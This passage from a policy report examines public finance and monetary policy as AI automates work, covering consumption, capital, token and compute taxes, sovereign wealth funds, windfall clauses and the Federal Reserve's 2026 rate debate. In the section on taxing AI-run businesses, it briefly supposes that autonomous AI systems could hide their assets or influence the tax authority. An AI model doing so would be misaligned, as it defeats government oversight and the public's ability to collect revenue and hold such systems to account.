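| Price shocks | At cost | Yes | +1.6 | −0.9 | +0.7 |
| System breaks | At cost | No | +0.5 | −2.1 | −1.6 |

RAND's text confirms the second row and the first row's business figure. The other totals and business figures come from Freedom Bunker, and the remaining labour figures follow by subtraction.

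If AI companies charge monopoly prices, much of what other firms save on wages becomes the AI companies' profit, which the government can tax. If they sell AI at cost, competition passes the saving on to customers. Law firms and accountants with fewer staff undercut each other, and since nearly everything people buy includes some legal, managerial or accounting work, prices fall across the economy. That leaves little profit to tax, and revenue from business taxes drops from 2.8% of GDP to 0.7%. If the displaced workers also stay out of work, the government has no new wages to tax and more people to support.

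Falling prices would also make the national debt harder to repay, as they did with farmers' debts before 1896. US federal debt is 101% of GDP, according to The Center Square. If GDP shrank by 5% in dollar terms, the ratio would rise to 106% without any new borrowing.

Oddly, the table shows labour taxes rising when nobody finds new work. Freedom Bunker suggests that they rise only as a share of GDP, because GDP shrinks in dollars. If so, the table understates the lost revenue. With GDP 5% smaller, revenue in the last scenario would fall from 16.8% of the original GDP to 14.4%, a loss of 2.4 points instead of 1.6. The gain in the "Price shocks" scenario would become a small loss.

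RAND also claims that displacing 10% of high earners would cause a fiscal shock comparable to a recession. The top tenth of earners pay 76% of federal individual income tax, which is about a third of all federal revenue. If one in ten of them lost all their income, the government would lose 3% to 4% of its revenue. That would match only a mild recession, since federal receipts fell about 17% in fiscal 2009, during a severe one.

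### Whether growth would fill the gap

Faster growth could offset some or all of these losses. Economists at Yale's Budget Lab project that rapid AI growth would add up to $216 billion, or 3.3%, to federal revenue by 2030, according to TaxProf Blog's *How Potential AI Futures Would Play Out in the Current Tax System* (2026). The gain would be smaller if the new income went mostly to capital. The full $216 billion would equal a tenth of the deficit expected that year, according to Axios' *Don't count on AI to fix America's deficit problem* (2026).

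The effect is larger over 30 years. Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner estimate that AI could leave federal debt around 50 percentage points of GDP below the 175% that the Congressional Budget Office projects for 2056. *How the rise of AI matters for fiscal policy*, their column in World Commerce Review, argues that displacement could hurt workers badly without changing the budget outlook, but this assumes that other people work more to make up for the lost labour. RAND's bad scenarios assume no such recovery, which explains much of the disagreement. A Brookings model falls in between. In it, a large productivity gain could cut the annual deficit from 6% of GDP to 2%, but effects particular to AI, such as longer lives and lightly taxed profits, could undo more than half of that improvement.

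Governments therefore can't be sure they will need new taxes, but they do need a tax system that still works if the labour share falls.

### Taxing consumption first

Korinek and Lockwood (2025), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, divide the transition into two stages. They would rely mainly on consumption taxes in the first stage, when machines take over much of the work but people still do most of the consuming. They would tax AI systems themselves in the second, when autonomous systems produce most of the value and use a growing share of resources.

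They also worked out the most that a government can collect from labour. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, reproduce the formula:

maximum labour tax revenue ÷ GDP = (1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

Here α is the capital share of income, so 1 − α is the labour share, and ε measures how much taxable work shrinks when tax rises. With ε at 0.5, the limit is 43% of GDP when the labour share is 55%, and 26% when it is 30%. If the labour share fell to 10%, the limit would be 9.5%, less than the US federal government collects from individuals today. Reaching these limits would take tax rates of nearly 80% or more, so governments would run into trouble well before then.

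A consumption tax reaches the owners of capital when they spend their profits, but it doesn't discourage them from investing. An owner who receives $1 million and buys a yacht pays VAT on it. If she buys servers for her company instead, she pays nothing until the servers earn money and she spends it. A yearly tax on her profits would take part of what the servers earn, so she might buy fewer of them.

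RAND estimates that a US VAT with a rebate for poorer households would raise $200 billion to $300 billion a year in 2018 dollars, or about 30% more in today's dollars. The US is the only major economy without a VAT and would have to build a new system to collect it. The rebate matters because poor households spend nearly everything they receive. With a 10% VAT on all purchases and a rebate of $1,500 for each adult, someone who spends $15,000 a year breaks even, while someone who spends $150,000 pays $13,500 after the rebate.

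Consumption taxes collect little from very rich people relative to their gains, because they spend so little of them. A founder whose shares rise by $1 billion and who spends $10 million would pay $1 million under a 10% VAT, or 0.1% of the gain. Korinek and Lockwood think taxing some goods more heavily than others may become useful again in the first stage. Higher rates on luxuries would help a little, but they would not apply to unspent gains.

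### Taxing capital without discouraging investment

In *The future of tax policy*, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) want governments to distinguish AI services that people consume from productive investment. According to *Korinek & Lockwood — Public Finance in the Age of AI*, a summary by supporters of land taxes, they would exempt the ordinary return that investors need on capital but heavily tax income from things in fixed supply, such as land, radio frequencies and unique datasets. Raising the tax on the land under a data centre wouldn't move that land abroad or reduce its supply.

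A profits tax can leave the ordinary return on investment untaxed if firms deduct the full cost of an investment immediately. Suppose a firm spends $100 million on chips that earn $20 million a year, and the tax rate is 30%. The deduction saves the firm $30 million in tax, which in effect makes the government a silent partner with a 30% stake. The firm has put in $70 million and keeps $14 million of the yearly profit, a 20% return, the same as without the tax.

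RAND regards fast write-offs as a subsidy for replacing workers. The Tax Foundation, an American think tank, replies that firms already deduct wages in full, so an immediate write-off treats machines the same way. This is mostly right, but a firm that borrows to buy the machines can usually deduct the interest too, which amounts to a subsidy. Payroll tax also favours software, because an employer owes nothing on software but 7.65 cents on each dollar of wages, though most of that tax applies only up to a wage cap.

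RAND suggests replacing the employer's payroll tax with a tax on profits, but this would roughly double the effective tax rate on business income. RAND also proposes a tax that rises with profit per worker. In Carter Price's example in RAND's *Preserving Jobs and Tax Revenue in the Age of AI* (2026), a company with $1 million in profit and 100 employees makes $10,000 per worker. If it lays off all but ten, it makes $100,000 per worker and moves into a higher bracket.

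Firms could easily get around such a tax. An AI company with $1 billion in profit and 1,000 employees makes $1 million per worker. If it buys a cleaning company with 99,000 staff and hardly any profit, the figure falls to about $10,000, although nobody has gained a job.

Taxing long-term capital gains like wages is simpler and would raise at least $100 billion a year. Under current law, heirs never pay tax on gains made before the owner's death, and ending that rule would raise tens of billions more. Together with a VAT, these changes could come close to covering the roughly $500 billion a year lost in RAND's worst scenario.

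### Taxing businesses that AI runs

In Korinek and Lockwood's second stage, AI systems might own companies, buy chips and power, and expand without any human spending the profits. A tax on human consumption would miss most of that economy. Korinek and Lockwood treat how much to tax these systems as a harvesting problem, like deciding how many fish to take from a lake.

Suppose AI-run businesses are worth 100 and grow 10% a year if untaxed. A government that takes 10% of their value each year collects 10 a year forever. One that takes 5% collects 5 at first, but the businesses keep growing, and after about 14 years it collects more than 10 a year. The right rate therefore depends on how much people value income now compared with income later.

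The calculation assumes that governments could still collect tax from such systems. If the systems could hide their assets or influence the tax authority, the tax rate would hardly matter. Irwin and colleagues set the second stage aside because it occurs only in the most extreme forecasts. That is reasonable for a tax law written now, but less so for a 25-year plan.

### Token, compute and robot taxes

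Many politicians prefer to tax AI directly. Senator Mark Kelly wants a 50% tax on AI companies' excess profits, and Representative Greg Casar wants an AI tax that rises with unemployment. OpenAI has also called for taxes on automated labour, as PYMNTS's *OpenAI Calls for AI Taxes to Protect Safety Nets* reported.

A token tax applies to the small pieces of text that AI models process and that providers already count for billing. Under Irwin and colleagues' plan, a 10% tax would add ten cents to each dollar of tokens sold. Cloud companies would first check the counts from outside the model. If that failed, they would use a standard rate based on average use, and as a last resort they would inspect the model's workings. The tax distorts the choice of model, because less efficient models use more tokens for the same task. The same sentence can also take more tokens in one language than in another,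 so Irwin and colleagues want separate rates. Firms could avoid the tax by running an open-weight model on their own computers.

Irwin and colleagues would charge the token tax only to final consumers, so that it doesn't discourage firms from investing in AI. A family would pay the tax when it used a chatbot, but a bank that replaced its call centre with one would not. The tax would therefore miss most of the AI use that displaces workers, and would be little more than a VAT on chatbots.

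A compute tax charges companies for the calculations, counted in FLOPs, that they run to train or operate their AI models. EU law already uses a FLOP threshold to decide which general-purpose models need extra safety measures, as National Law Review's *Will Businesses be Taxed for Using AI?* explains. But the tax would also make AI more expensive for drug research and weather forecasting, as the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo objected in 聯合新聞網's *課徵算力稅 美國主流議題*, a Taiwanese report on the American debate. Companies could avoid the tax by moving their data centres abroad.

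A robot tax falls on firms that replace people with machines. Xavier Oberson, a tax law professor in Geneva, would tax firms on an estimate of the salary a person would have earned for the same work. He took the idea from Switzerland's tax on the rent that homeowners save by living in their own homes. That rent can be estimated from the housing market, but nobody knows how many bookkeepers a spreadsheet replaces. If the tax depended on dismissals instead, an old firm that dismissed three bookkeepers would pay it, while a start-up that never hired any would not. Firms could also avoid the tax by no longer hiring.

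None of these taxes would raise much yet. Americans spend about $700 billion a year on building and running AI, compared with $16 trillion on labour, according to Hindustan Times. Replacing half a trillion dollars would require a tax of about 70% on AI spending, even if the tax didn't reduce that spending. A 10% tax on the AI services that Korinek and McKelvey counted for 2025 would have raised about $16 billion. RAND's *Tax Policy Options to Promote Employment* (2026) recommends taxing outcomes rather than particular technologies, and the small AI tax base is a good reason to do so.

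### When steering technology beats redistribution

Simon Johnson, an MIT economist and Nobel laureate, favours a compute tax for a different reason: to slow automation and push companies towards technology that creates work. Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz, another Nobel laureate, have studied when it makes sense to steer technology in this way. Summarising their result in his keynote, Korinek said that if redistributing money is costly, it is efficient to also steer towards technologies that raise the lowest incomes. But steering becomes less powerful and less desirable as labour's role in the economy declines.

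Suppose technology A produces 100, of which workers get 40 and owners 60. Technology B produces 97, of which workers get 50 and owners 47. If redistribution cost nothing, A would be the better choice, because owners could pay workers 10 and both groups would have 50. But taxes discourage some useful activity, and collecting them costs money. If 30% of the money is lost in these ways, owners must give up 14.3 for workers to receive 10, which leaves owners with 45.7 instead of the 47 they would have under B. In this example, steering towards B is better if redistribution wastes more than about 23% of the money.

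Now suppose labour hardly matters. Under A, workers get 4 and owners 96, and under B, workers get 5 and owners 92. Steering from A to B costs owners 4 to give workers 1, so it is the better choice only if redistribution would waste more than three-quarters of the money.

Steering is therefore most useful early in the transition. A government could, for example, fund software that helps nurses diagnose more illnesses. But officials would have to guess which inventions will help workers, and they could easily guess wrong or favour firms with good lobbyists.

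### Sovereign funds and shares for every citizen

A government can also own part of the capital itself. Alaska began saving oil money in a permanent fund in 1977. The fund was worth about $80 billion in 2025 and paid each eligible resident $1,000 that year. Norway's fund was worth about $2 trillion in 2025, or more than $350,000 for each Norwegian, but it pays no dividend to individuals. The government may spend the fund's expected return, about 3% a year, which covers roughly a quarter of its budget.

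The size of fund needed to pay every adult is

fund = number of adults × yearly payment ÷ rate of return

Paying each of the 268 million American adults $1,000 a year would require a fund of $6.7 trillion, assuming a 4% return after inflation. That is more than three times the size of Norway's fund. If the government saved $268 billion a year, roughly what a modest VAT might raise, and reinvested the returns, it would reach that sum in about 18 years. Paying each adult $12,000 a year would require $80 trillion, more than all listed American companies were worth in 2025. A fund can therefore add to people's incomes within a generation, but it is very unlikely to replace wages unless capital becomes far more valuable.

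Senator Bernie Sanders wants to build a fund much faster. Infostart's *AI- és robotadót szorgalmaznak* (2026) reported that under his plan, AI companies with at least $200 million in AI revenue would pay a tax in shares until the public owned half of each company. Half of Anthropic would be worth $1 trillion at the $2 trillion valuation it reportedly sought for its stock market listing. An annual payout of 4% of that stake would give each adult about $150 a year. Michael Mills's proposed share tax, which would be tied to a job-disruption index, could fill a fund more slowly, from a much wider range of companies.

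With universal basic capital, each citizen owns shares directly, and the government has to decide whether people may sell them. Russia gave its citizens privatisation vouchers in 1992, and many sold theirs for very little, which helped a small group gain control of large companies. The US offers a cautious version, a $1,000 investment account for children born from 2025 to 2028, which they can't touch until they are 18. At 4% a year after inflation, the money would grow to about $2,000 by then.

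### Windfall pledges

Companies can also promise to share enormous profits if they ever earn them. In 2020 Cullen O'Keefe and co-authors proposed a "windfall clause", a binding contract under which an AI company gives away a rising share of its profits above 0.1% of world output, or about $115 billion today. In their example schedule, the company gives 1% of profits between that level and 1% of world output, and 20% of profits above 1%. A company that earned $150 billion would pay about $350 million, and one that earned $2 trillion would pay about $180 billion.

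A company gives up little by signing a windfall clause while windfall profits remain unlikely, so agreement is easier now than later. But once the profits arrive, its owners will have a strong reason to escape the pledge. OpenAI capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, with the rest going to its non-profit parent, then dropped the cap when it restructured in 2025. A windfall clause would need a beneficiary that could sue to enforce it, and it would have to bind any company that bought the signatory.

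Personal pledges are a weaker substitute. Hindustan Times notes that all seven Anthropic founders have promised to give away 80% of their wealth. Donors choose which causes to support, so a finance ministry can't count on the money, and gifts to charity leave less private wealth to tax.

### Which policies would last

Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, used one model to compare policies ranging from a token tax to universal basic capital. Output in their model is

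Y = F(K, G(H, AI))

In this model, production needs both physical capital (K), which includes computers and robots, and mental work (G), which combines human mental work (H) with AI software. Neither can replace the other, since software does nothing without a machine to run on. While AI is only a tool, human work remains essential and people keep a large share of income. Once AI can do every essential task, it grows much faster than human work can. Physical capital then becomes the bottleneck, and its share of income rises towards 100%.

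Growiec and colleagues conclude that only policies that spread the ownership of this capital, or the income from it, can reduce inequality for long. They favour universal basic capital, or a basic income that is funded by capital taxes and rises with capital income. Ownership is very unequal today. On the Gini scale, where 0 means that everyone has the same and 1 means that one person has everything, US income before redistribution scores 0.42, wealth 0.75 and shares in listed companies more than 0.9.

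In a country where average income is 100, someone with an average wage and no capital earns 55 when the labour share is 55% and 10 when it is 10%. At the lower share, a basic income funded by a 30% wage tax would give her only 3, exactly what she pays in tax. If a 30% tax on capital income funded it instead, she would receive 27 and have 37 in all.

The model deliberately leaves out how people and markets react, so it can't show how much less owners would save if the government taxed capital heavily. Concern about this loss of saving is the main reason Korinek and Lockwood start with taxes on consumption. The two papers are compatible if governments use a VAT for revenue early on and gradually buy capital with part of the proceeds.

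*The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (Jackson and Kanik, 2026) models an earlier period in which people still build the AI. The wages of workers whom AI can replace fall, while those of the engineers who build it rise faster than GDP. If a monopoly sells the AI, its profits are at first too small to compensate the workers who lose, so the government also has to tax the engineers. As AI improves, a tax on the monopoly's profits becomes enough. This result is a reason not to fund early support with a windfall tax alone, though the model assumes that engineers work just as much however heavily the government taxes them.

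### Slower investment, capital flight and political control

ITIF argues that higher taxes on capital could slow AI adoption and reduce research spending, which would leave less income to share. This objection is strong against taxes on chips or on ordinary returns, but much weaker against a VAT, a land tax or a profits tax with immediate write-offs. A government could also set higher rates that take effect only once the labour share has fallen, though investors might act before then, as they might under Mills's share tax.

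Capital flight is a serious problem for wealth taxes. Eleven rich countries had a wealth tax in 1990, and only four do now. A US wealth tax would also need a constitutional amendment, according to RAND. Governments can limit how much companies gain from moving by cooperating on tax. Participants in the crisis exercises behind RAND's *Infinite Potential* recommended international coordination on AI taxes. But agreement takes years, and in 2025 the G7 agreed to exempt American companies from much of the global minimum tax. It is safer to tax things that can't easily move, especially land and sales to local customers.

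Public funds have the opposite problem, because politicians can reach them too easily. In 2016 Alaska's governor cut that year's dividend roughly in half, and the legislature has argued over the amount ever since. Al Jazeera's *من سيدفع الضرائب في عصر الذكاء الاصطناعي؟* reports critics' warning that under the Sanders plan, a government that owned half of the AI companies would profit from regulating them lightly. Sanders wants the large stake partly to give the public a say in how the companies develop AI, so for him political influence is an advantage. A fund meant only to provide income could avoid most of the conflict if it held small, non-voting stakes in thousands of companies and the law limited yearly withdrawals.

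### Countries that use AI but don't own it

Most countries will buy AI from American or Chinese companies. In the model by Growiec and colleagues, a share of the income from capital and AI goes abroad, which affects local people in the same way as if autonomous machines kept it.

Suppose firms in such a country replace staff who cost $20 billion a year with foreign AI that costs $10 billion. With a 35% tax on wages, the government loses $7 billion. A 25% tax on the firms' extra profit brings back $2.5 billion. A 10% token tax would add $1 billion, leaving the government $3.5 billion short. If the token tax exempted business use, it would bring in nothing.

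Irwin and colleagues still see the token tax as a way for poorer countries to get a share of the revenue, because governments would collect it where people use the AI rather than where the data centre is. They acknowledge that AI superpowers might block it, and Canada's experience suggests this concern is justified. In June 2025, Canada cancelled its digital services tax, which fell mostly on American companies, after President Trump broke off trade talks over it. An ordinary VAT on imported AI services would be harder to attack, since local suppliers would pay the same rate.

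A country without an AI industry can also buy shares in other countries' AI companies. Nvidia and Microsoft are among the largest holdings of Norway's sovereign wealth fund, so Norway would gain from an AI boom even if its own wage taxes fell. Other governments could use smaller funds of this kind as insurance, though the shares could fall sharply in an investment bust. Poor countries rarely have spare money to invest, so they would probably depend on taxing AI services where people use them, and on rich countries or companies agreeing to share some of their gains from AI.

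## How to run monetary policy during rapid automation

A central bank slows price rises by raising interest rates, which makes borrowing more expensive and reduces spending. The full effect takes a year or more, so officials have to judge where the economy is heading. AI makes that harder because it pushes prices up now and may lower them later. Data centres already need chips, copper, electricity and electricians. The software that runs in them may let firms produce more cheaply, but probably not for some years. A central bank that raises rates in response to the higher prices may hold back the investment that would make production cheaper. But if it waits for cheaper production that never comes, people may start to expect high inflation and build it into wages and prices.

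### The dispute at the Federal Reserve

The US Federal Reserve faced this choice in autumn 2026, when inflation had been above its 2% target for more than five years. In September the Fed raised its benchmark rate to between 3.75% and 4%, its first increase in more than three years, as CBS News' *What the Fed's interest rate hike reveals about Warsh, Trump and inflation* (2026) reported. On 28 October its rate-setting committee voted 10–2 to leave the rate there, with Governor Lisa Cook and Cleveland Fed president Beth Hammack voting for another increase. A governor and a regional president had not dissented together since 1992, according to Gioino's *For the first time since 1992, a Fed governor and president dissented* (2026).

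Annual inflation excluding food and energy then rose from 3.1% in September to 3.3% in October, Mint's *Wild market swings are colliding with a Fed bent on taming inflation* reported. By late November, investors overwhelmingly expected the Fed to raise interest rates again at its meeting on 8–9 December.

Kevin Warsh, who became Fed chairman in May, thinks that rising productivity may let the economy grow faster without as much inflation. After the October vote, he said that most of his colleagues did not think the economy was running too hot, and that he saw no need to "throw sand in the gears" (Geo News, *Fed keeps rates unchanged as strong growth and stubborn inflation complicate outlook*, 2026). He has also linked the surge in AI investment to inflation pressure, in a speech in Bangkok on 16 October (Almazora, *Warsh touts US economic resilience, keeps coy on next rate move*, 2026). But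 a month later he gave a speech about AI and the economy without mentioning inflation (Rugaber, *Warsh grapples with AI’s potential economic impact, steers clear of its inflation*).

Many of his colleagues are more worried. John Williams, president of the New York Fed, said his main concern was the strength of demand, much of it related to AI. Austan Goolsbee of the Chicago Fed said businesses had told him that prices for anything electrical were "going through the roof". Philip Jefferson, the vice chairman, said AI investment was raising inflation now while the productivity gains had yet to arrive, according to the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat. Smartphone prices rose in October at the fastest pace on record, partly because data centres had driven up the cost of chips and other components.

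More expensive electronics probably add little to inflation directly. If phones and computers make up 2% of household spending, a 10% rise in their prices adds only 0.2 percentage points to inflation, while core inflation was 1.3 points above the target. Tariffs, the Iran war and housing costs also raised prices. AI could add more to inflation by raising general demand, for example when builders' wages rise or shareholders spend some of their gains, but that effect is much harder to measure.

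Even if Warsh is right about productivity, lower interest rates may not follow. Hartmann and Maver (2025), in *Implications of Artificial Intelligence for Monetary Policy*, point out that in standard theory faster productivity growth raises the natural interest rate (r*). A family that expects higher pay next year may buy a car this year, and a firm that expects higher sales may build a factory. Both add to demand before the extra output exists. Levin (2026), in *Warsh's AI optimism may box him in at the Fed*, similarly calls the idea that AI will reduce inflation a long-run bet.

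Optimists have a good precedent from the 1990s. In 1996 Alan Greenspan, then the Fed chairman, persuaded his colleagues not to raise rates because he thought official figures understated productivity growth. Unemployment fell to about 4% by 2000 without a surge in inflation. But inflation was already low and stable when Greenspan made that argument, whereas Warsh started after five years of inflation above the target. Warsh has also said himself that productivity has not yet shown a definitive, lasting improvement. His colleagues therefore had the better case for raising rates in autumn 2026, though the evidence could change within a year or two.

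Higher interest rates also weigh heavily on the AI industry. Warsh has said that AI investment is sensitive to rates and cited this as a sign that the September increase was working, according to The Business Times' *After Fed's expected hold on rates, Warsh paints sanguine picture*. That sensitivity makes rate increases effective but risky. AI-related debt was on track to exceed $800 billion in 2026, and a wave of defaults could turn a slowdown into a recession.

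### The task force and its scenarios

In June 2026 the Federal Reserve announced five task forces to review how it works, including one on productivity and jobs. The Fed's *Productivity and Jobs* (2026) lists that task force's leaders as the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, the Stanford economist Charles Jones, who is on leave at Anthropic, and Asha Sharma, a Microsoft executive. Democratic senators objected that all three had financial ties to the AI industry and that none represented workers. FedScoop's *Democrats stump for labor representation on Fed’s AI task force* reported that Warsh had already answered similar criticism by saying the Fed had not "outsourced this decision to three people".

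The senators' objection has some merit, because the task force has to judge whether workers will share in the gains. In a speech at Jackson Hole, Warsh said it was "not obvious" where the returns on AI capital would go.

On 16 November, at a conference of the task force in San Francisco, Warsh described three scenarios that Fed staff had begun to model. He stressed that they were illustrations, not forecasts. EdexLive's *US Federal Reserve Chairman warns artificial intelligence boom could displace workers* reported them as follows.

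| Scenario | Growth | Employment |
|---|---|---|
| Shared gains | Stays above its long-run average | Close to full employment |
| Displacement | Above its long-run average | Unemployment above the level consistent with full employment |
| Disappointment | Slows after share prices fall, then recovers without productivity gains | A more notable rise in unemployment |

A central bank would cut rates in the third scenario, at least if inflation were low. The right response to the second scenario is harder to determine because it depends on what happens to prices, which Warsh didn't specify.

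### Canada and Europe

The Bank of Canada raised its rate on 28 October, the same day the Federal Reserve left its rate unchanged. Analysts at Standard Chartered contrasted Warsh with the Canadian central bankers, who worried that firms would pass on higher oil prices and raise their own prices more easily.

The European Central Bank (ECB) and the Bank of England would face a different version of the problem. European countries have invested less in AI than the US but buy chips on the same world market, so their electronics prices can rise without an equally large investment boom. Higher European interest rates can't do much about the world price of chips. They can only discourage European firms and workers from responding with further price and wage increases.

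Central banks' legal mandates differ too. The Federal Reserve must pursue both maximum employment and stable prices. The ECB and the Bank of England must put price stability first and support employment and growth only as far as that allows. If AI raised both unemployment and inflation, these two banks would have less freedom than the Fed to tolerate the inflation.

### How automation can cause a slump

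Fornaro and Wolf (2026), in *Macroeconomic Policies for AI*, built a model of what happens when automation moves income from workers to owners of capital. They divide all production into tasks. Machines do a share J of the tasks and people do the rest. Firms spend the same amount on every task, so

labour share = 1 − J

If AI raises the share of tasks that machines do from 35% to 45%, workers' share of national income falls from 65% to 55%.

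Workers in the model spend everything they earn. Owners save much of their income, and the richer they are, the larger the share they save. Fornaro and Wolf first suppose that the central bank keeps the inflation-adjusted interest rate constant. In that case, the amount owners spend on consumption and investment doesn't change. If D is that amount and Y is output, then

Y = (1 − J) × Y + D, so Y = D ÷ J

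Suppose output starts at 100, with workers spending 65 and owners 35. AI then raises J, the owners' share of income, from 0.35 to 0.45, but owners still spend 35. Workers now get 55 out of every 100, so their spending falls by 10 and firms sell only 90. Workers get 55% of those sales, or 49.5, so total spending falls again, to 84.5. Each drop is smaller than the last, and output settles at 35 ÷ 0.45, or about 78.

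| | Before | After, with no policy response |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks done by machines (J) | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| Output | 100 | 78 |
| Workers' income | 65 | 43 |
| Owners' income | 35 | 35 |

Each firm automates to cut its costs and sell more, but the workers it replaces were other firms' customers. As a result, workers lose a third of their income, and owners gain nothing. Fornaro and Wolf call this a "paradox of productivity" because the economy could produce more than before but sells less.

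The shift in this example is large, roughly what economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues expect by 2050 if AI progress is rapid. Fornaro and Wolf use a smaller shift, from 0.40 to 0.43, which reduces output by about 7%. They stress that they are not predicting a slump and argue that the outcome depends on policy, because a central bank that cut rates enough could turn the slump into a boom.

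### Why prices may rise first

The boom has a cost. With machines doing more of the tasks, firms will employ everyone only if labour becomes cheaper. At full employment, the average wage after inflation is

real wage = (1 − J) × output per worker

Suppose output per worker starts at 100, so the real wage is 65. When J rises to 0.45, output per worker at first increases only to 105. The real wage must then fall to 0.55 × 105, or about 58, a drop of 11%. Employers rarely cut money wages, because workers resent it. If money wages stay the same, prices must rise by about 13% for the real wage to fall that far, which is around 2.4% a year over five years.

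Higher productivity reduces the need for prices to rise. If output per worker rose by 18%, the real wage could stay at 65 and prices would not have to rise. A larger gain would push prices down. In this model, the inflationary inventions are those that replace workers without raising productivity much, which economists call "so-so technologies".

In Fornaro and Wolf's example, productivity gains are tiny at first and reach about 10% once firms have built enough new equipment. Their equations imply that inflation is about two percentage points higher in the first year if the central bank keeps everyone employed. If it allows no inflation, employment falls by about 4% that year. Later, as productivity catches up, inflation drops slightly below the target.

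American prices rose in autumn 2026 partly because data-centre developers were competing for scarce chips and equipment, which is an ordinary excess of demand. Unemployment was 4%, and real wages had begun to rise again, according to The Business Times' *Time for Warsh to be himself*. The model describes a different situation, which could arise later if AI displaced many more workers.

### The natural rate rises, then falls

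In the model, the natural interest rate rises at first because firms borrow and spend heavily to automate. Once they have built what they need, investment slows and workers' weak spending has more effect. The natural rate then falls below where it started, and the central bank has to cut its own rate to keep people employed.

The central bank may not be able to cut interest rates far enough. Fornaro and Wolf start with a natural interest rate of 0.5% and assume that the central bank can't push the inflation-adjusted rate below zero. In their example, the economy hits that limit and gets stuck with unemployment and low investment, which economists call a liquidity trap.

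Their limit is stricter than the one most central banks face, because when inflation is 2%, a policy rate of zero is a real rate of minus 2%. In the model, the natural rate in the example falls only to about minus 0.4%, so a central bank with a credible 2% target could still reach it. But if J rises from 0.35 to 0.45, with the same starting rate, the natural rate falls to about minus 1.9%. The central bank would then have almost no room to cut rates further in an ordinary recession. The danger of a trap therefore depends on how far the labour share falls.

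The historical evidence is mixed. Fornaro and Wolf cite Sophia Cho and John Williams, the New York Fed president, who found that the labour share and the natural rate have tended to move together. Hartmann and Maver cite a study of 19 countries by Claudio Borio and co-authors, who found no systematic link between long-term interest rates and either productivity or inequality. Central banks should therefore not assume that the natural rate will follow a particular path when they set policy.

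### Why employment subsidies would help

In Fornaro and Wolf's model, the central bank's only tool is the interest rate, and lowering it helps employment but raises inflation. They therefore suggest that the government pay part of firms' wage bills or cut the taxes on employing people. The subsidy reduces firms' costs, which holds prices down, and raises workers' income, which supports demand.

If the government pays a share s of each wage, workers' share of income becomes

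(1 − J) ÷ (1 − s)

With J at 0.45, a subsidy of 15.4% restores the workers' share to 65%. An employer would pay about $50,800 of a $60,000 wage, and the government would pay the other $9,200. The subsidy also cancels the pressure on prices, because it lowers firms' labour costs by as much as full employment requires without changing workers' pay.

The subsidy would cost 10% of national income, or about $3 trillion a year in the US. This equals the ten points of income that moved from workers to owners. In the model, owners pay for the subsidy through a lump-sum tax, which doesn't depend on how much they earn or invest. No real government has such a tax, and heavier taxes on capital could reduce investment.

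Smaller versions are more realistic. Abolishing the US employer payroll tax would cut the cost of most workers by about 7%, a little under half of what the example requires. German employers pay social contributions of roughly 20% on top of wages, so Germany has more to cut. Either government would have to replace the lost revenue, which funds pensions and health care.

At full employment, a subsidy adds to demand, so the central bank has to raise rates and firms invest less. In a slump, it encourages investment because firms expect more customers. A subsidy would have been a poor choice for the US in autumn 2026, when demand was already strong. It belongs in a contingency plan, to be triggered only when employment is weak and the labour share is falling.

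Employment subsidies also differ from income support for people who have lost their jobs. They go through employers and keep people in work, so they don't help anyone whom no firm would hire even with the subsidy. If the subsidy were very large, some firms would stop automating altogether, and the country would lose part of the productivity gain. Fornaro and Wolf assume that the subsidy stays small enough to avoid this.

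### The assumptions that matter most

The slump depends heavily on the assumption that workers have only their wages to live on. In the example where J rises from 0.35 to 0.45, output would fall to about 93 instead of 78 if savings or benefits replaced half of any income workers lose and the benefits didn't reduce what owners spend. Income support can therefore prevent some of the slump without a rate cut.

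The model also leaves out new kinds of work for people and any lasting increase in the rate of innovation. Fornaro and Wolf admit that this makes their view of AI pessimistic. If owners expected much faster growth, they might spend and invest enough to prevent the slump. The model also assumes a closed economy. A small country could sell more abroad when its own workers spend less, but a country that imports its AI would also lose the owners' spending.

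The inflation result holds only if money wages hardly fall and productivity gains come late. Both are plausible, since pay cuts are rare and firms usually take years to reorganise around a new technology. But workers might accept smaller raises if they feared losing their jobs to AI. With ordinary inflation of 2%, a year without a raise cuts real wages by about 2%, so part of the adjustment could happen without extra inflation.

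### Two forces on the natural rate

Unfinished notes by Korinek and the economist Mikael Juselius describe AI investment pushing the natural rate of interest up and worried workers' saving pulling it down. In Fornaro and Wolf's model, the rate falls because income goes to people who were already saving. The rate could fall for both reasons at once.

The strength of the second force, saving out of fear of layoffs, depends on how much households have already saved. A couple with a year's savings can hear about layoffs and still go on holiday, while a couple with none will probably cancel. If 20 million American households each saved an extra $500 a month, spending would fall by $120 billion a year, or about 0.4% of national income. That is much less than the AI investment boom added to demand in 2026, so the natural rate was probably higher than it would have been without AI.

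The two forces could reverse suddenly if AI disappointed investors. Investment would fall, and households would save more because their shares had lost value and their jobs looked less safe. Both changes would lower the natural rate, so a central bank that had raised rates during the boom would need to cut them quickly.

Korinek argues that monetary policy is too blunt a tool for job losses in particular sectors, and that fiscal policy is better. Suppose AI puts a fifth of a country's bookkeepers out of work while its builders have more orders than they can handle. A rate cut makes mortgages cheaper, so builders get even more orders and raise their prices. Accounting firms can also borrow more cheaply, but they may spend the money on more software rather than on bookkeepers. The government can help the bookkeepers directly with benefits or training, and the central bank can then set rates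 for the economy as a whole.

This division of labour works only if the government acts. If Congress did nothing, the Federal Reserve would probably come under pressure to cut rates to help the bookkeepers, and the cuts could raise inflation while doing little to improve their prospects.

### What a maximum-employment mandate can do

The Federal Reserve's legal duty to pursue maximum employment gives it a reason to cut rates when jobs are scarce, even if output is growing fast. Mary Daly, president of the San Francisco Fed, made this point in Axios' *How the Fed would respond to AI-pocalypse*. The Fed's mandate covers jobs and prices but not growth, so the duty still applies during a boom in output.

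The Federal Reserve has kept interest rates low before when output grew without much hiring. After the recession of 2001, American firms produced more without hiring many people, partly because earlier investment in computers had begun to raise productivity. Output grew 4.3% in 2003, but unemployment reached 6.3% that June. The Federal Reserve cut its interest rate to 1% and left it there for a year. Unemployment then fell to about 5% by 2005, though many economists think the low rates also contributed to the housing bubble.

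Low inflation made the 2003 rate cuts an easy choice. Cutting rates would be much harder with inflation at 3.3%. The 2003 cuts also worked because construction and other industries could employ more people. If AI could do most of the work that displaced people could do, cheaper credit would create few jobs for them.

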